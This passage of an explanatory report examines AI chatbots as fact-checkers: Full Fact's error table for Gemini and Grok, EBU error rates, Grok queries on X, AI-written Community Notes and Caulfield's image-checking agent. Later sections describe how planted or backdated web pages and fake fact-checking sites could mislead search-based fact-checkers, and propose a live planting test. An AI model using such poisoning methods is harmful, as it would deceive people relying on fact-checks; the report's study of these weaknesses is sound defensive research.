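| Video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Called real footage AI-generated |
| Video of a march in September 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Took it for a march in May 2026 |
| The mayor of New York | Grok | Denied that Zohran Mamdani held the office |
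| AI-generated video of a protest about the cost of living | Grok | Called it real |
| Fake picture of a human chain in Iran | Grok | Called it real |

The fall from 33 to six suggests that the articles helped, since a chatbot that searches the web could now find the answer. But Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so nobody can calculate error rates from its list or confirm that both rounds were the same size. Other outlets may also have published corrections between the two rounds. OpenAI and Google objected to the test.

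Five of the six later errors repeated earlier ones, so a published correction doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The chatbot may not have searched, may have used the wrong search terms, or may have found the article but failed to match it to the picture. The list doesn't show which of these happened, but the logs of a multi-step system could, if they recorded every search and every page it opened.

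Full Fact's results don't show that anyone tried to mislead the chatbots. The people who made the fake pictures mostly seem to have wanted to fool other people, but the pictures also misled the chatbots. Grok's mistake about the mayor could have happened without anyone trying to deceive it. The Independent's *Fact check* describes similar errors by Google Lens, whose AI summaries gave false information about widely shared images in an earlier Full Fact investigation.

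### How common ordinary errors are

Chatbots also make many mistakes about ordinary news. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to DW, a German broadcaster that took part, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors.

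These rates aren't comparable with the 5% in the study of Kremlin-linked stories, because the questions and the definitions of an error differ. But if a fifth of answers about the news contain major errors anyway, getting a false answer after publishing a false page isn't enough to show that the page caused it. Germain could easily show that his page caused the false answers because no other source for his contest existed. With the Pravda network, researchers need at least a citation, and even a citation doesn't prove that the model would have answered correctly without the page.

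A better test would be to ask the same questions before and after publishing a page, as Full Fact did with its corrections, and also to ask about similar subjects on which nobody publishes anything. If the answers changed only for subjects with a new page, the change would be hard to attribute to model updates or random variation.

### AI fact-checkers already in use

Many people use chatbots as fact-checkers, whether or not the chatbots were built for it. "Hey @Grok, is this true?" has become a common question on X, according to the AFP report *Hey chatbot, is this true?*, published by eNCA. During the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, users who asked chatbots to verify posts often received more false information. Technology platforms have also been reducing their use of human fact-checkers, according to the same report in The Star (2025). A new conflict is close to the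 worst case for a system that depends on search, because old and fake footage spreads before reliable reports appear.

In July 2025, X also began a pilot that lets AI programs write Community Notes, the short corrections that appear under some posts. Under the pilot's rules, X shows an AI-written note only if human contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, whereas a chatbot's reply appears without any such check. The raters could still approve a note based on a planted page, because agreement between people of different political views doesn't show that a source is genuine.

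Professional fact-checkers have begun to use agents that do more of the work. *Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) describes one that Caulfield built in about a month, drawing on eight years of experience with automated fact-checkers. In November 2026, he gave it 82 photographs from X and left it to run unsupervised overnight.

One picture supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a PlayStation 2 game together in 2004. The agent couldn't read SynthID, a watermark that identifies some AI-generated images, so it looked for other evidence. It found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox version would reach North American shops in June 2005. Either finding alone would cast doubt on the caption.

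In another case, the agent traced a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress to a newspaper photograph from a 2023 film set, in which he wore a black T-shirt and a checked miniskirt. The paper in his hand, the direction of his gaze and the cars behind him were the same in both images, so somebody had evidently altered the clothes.

Caulfield calls the results brilliant, and the examples are impressive, but he is judging his own tool, gives no error rate, and writes that the output still needs human validation. He predicts that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely AI-driven process. That seems a lot to conclude from 82 photographs, although his agent plainly does work that would take a person much longer.

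The decisive evidence in these examples would be fairly hard to plant. An attacker can publish a page today, but can't easily add a photograph to a newspaper's 2023 coverage or change a company's old announcement. Attackers can backdate pages on their own sites, so this protection depends on the agent preferring publishers with an established archive. Many of Caulfield's checks also relied on earlier fact-checks, which saves work but would let an attacker mislead the agent with a fake fact-checking site if the agent trusted it as much as a real one.

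Human reviewers may catch such cases if they open the sources. Someone who quickly reads 82 well-written reports could easily approve one that cites a fake archive, since it would look like the others. A reviewer with little time might do best to open only the page that determines each verdict and check who published it.

### The missing live test of a multi-step fact-checker

Nobody seems to have published a test in which outsiders plant pages on the open web and measure the verdicts of a multi-step fact-checker. Germain's test used the live web, but did not involve a multi-step system. Fact2Fiction tested such a system without the live web. Caulfield's agent was a multi-step system that used the live web, but it had no known attacker.

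Researchers could run such a test harmlessly by inventing several contests as silly as Germain's, publishing one page about each, and submitting claims about them to a search chatbot and to DEFAME with live search. For half of the contests, they could also publish a few honest pages saying that the event never took place. They would need to record both each system's answer and whether it retrieved the planted page, because a correct verdict might only mean that the search engine hadn't indexed the page. Afterwards, they would need to take the pages down and watch for copies, since other sites might have repeated the story.
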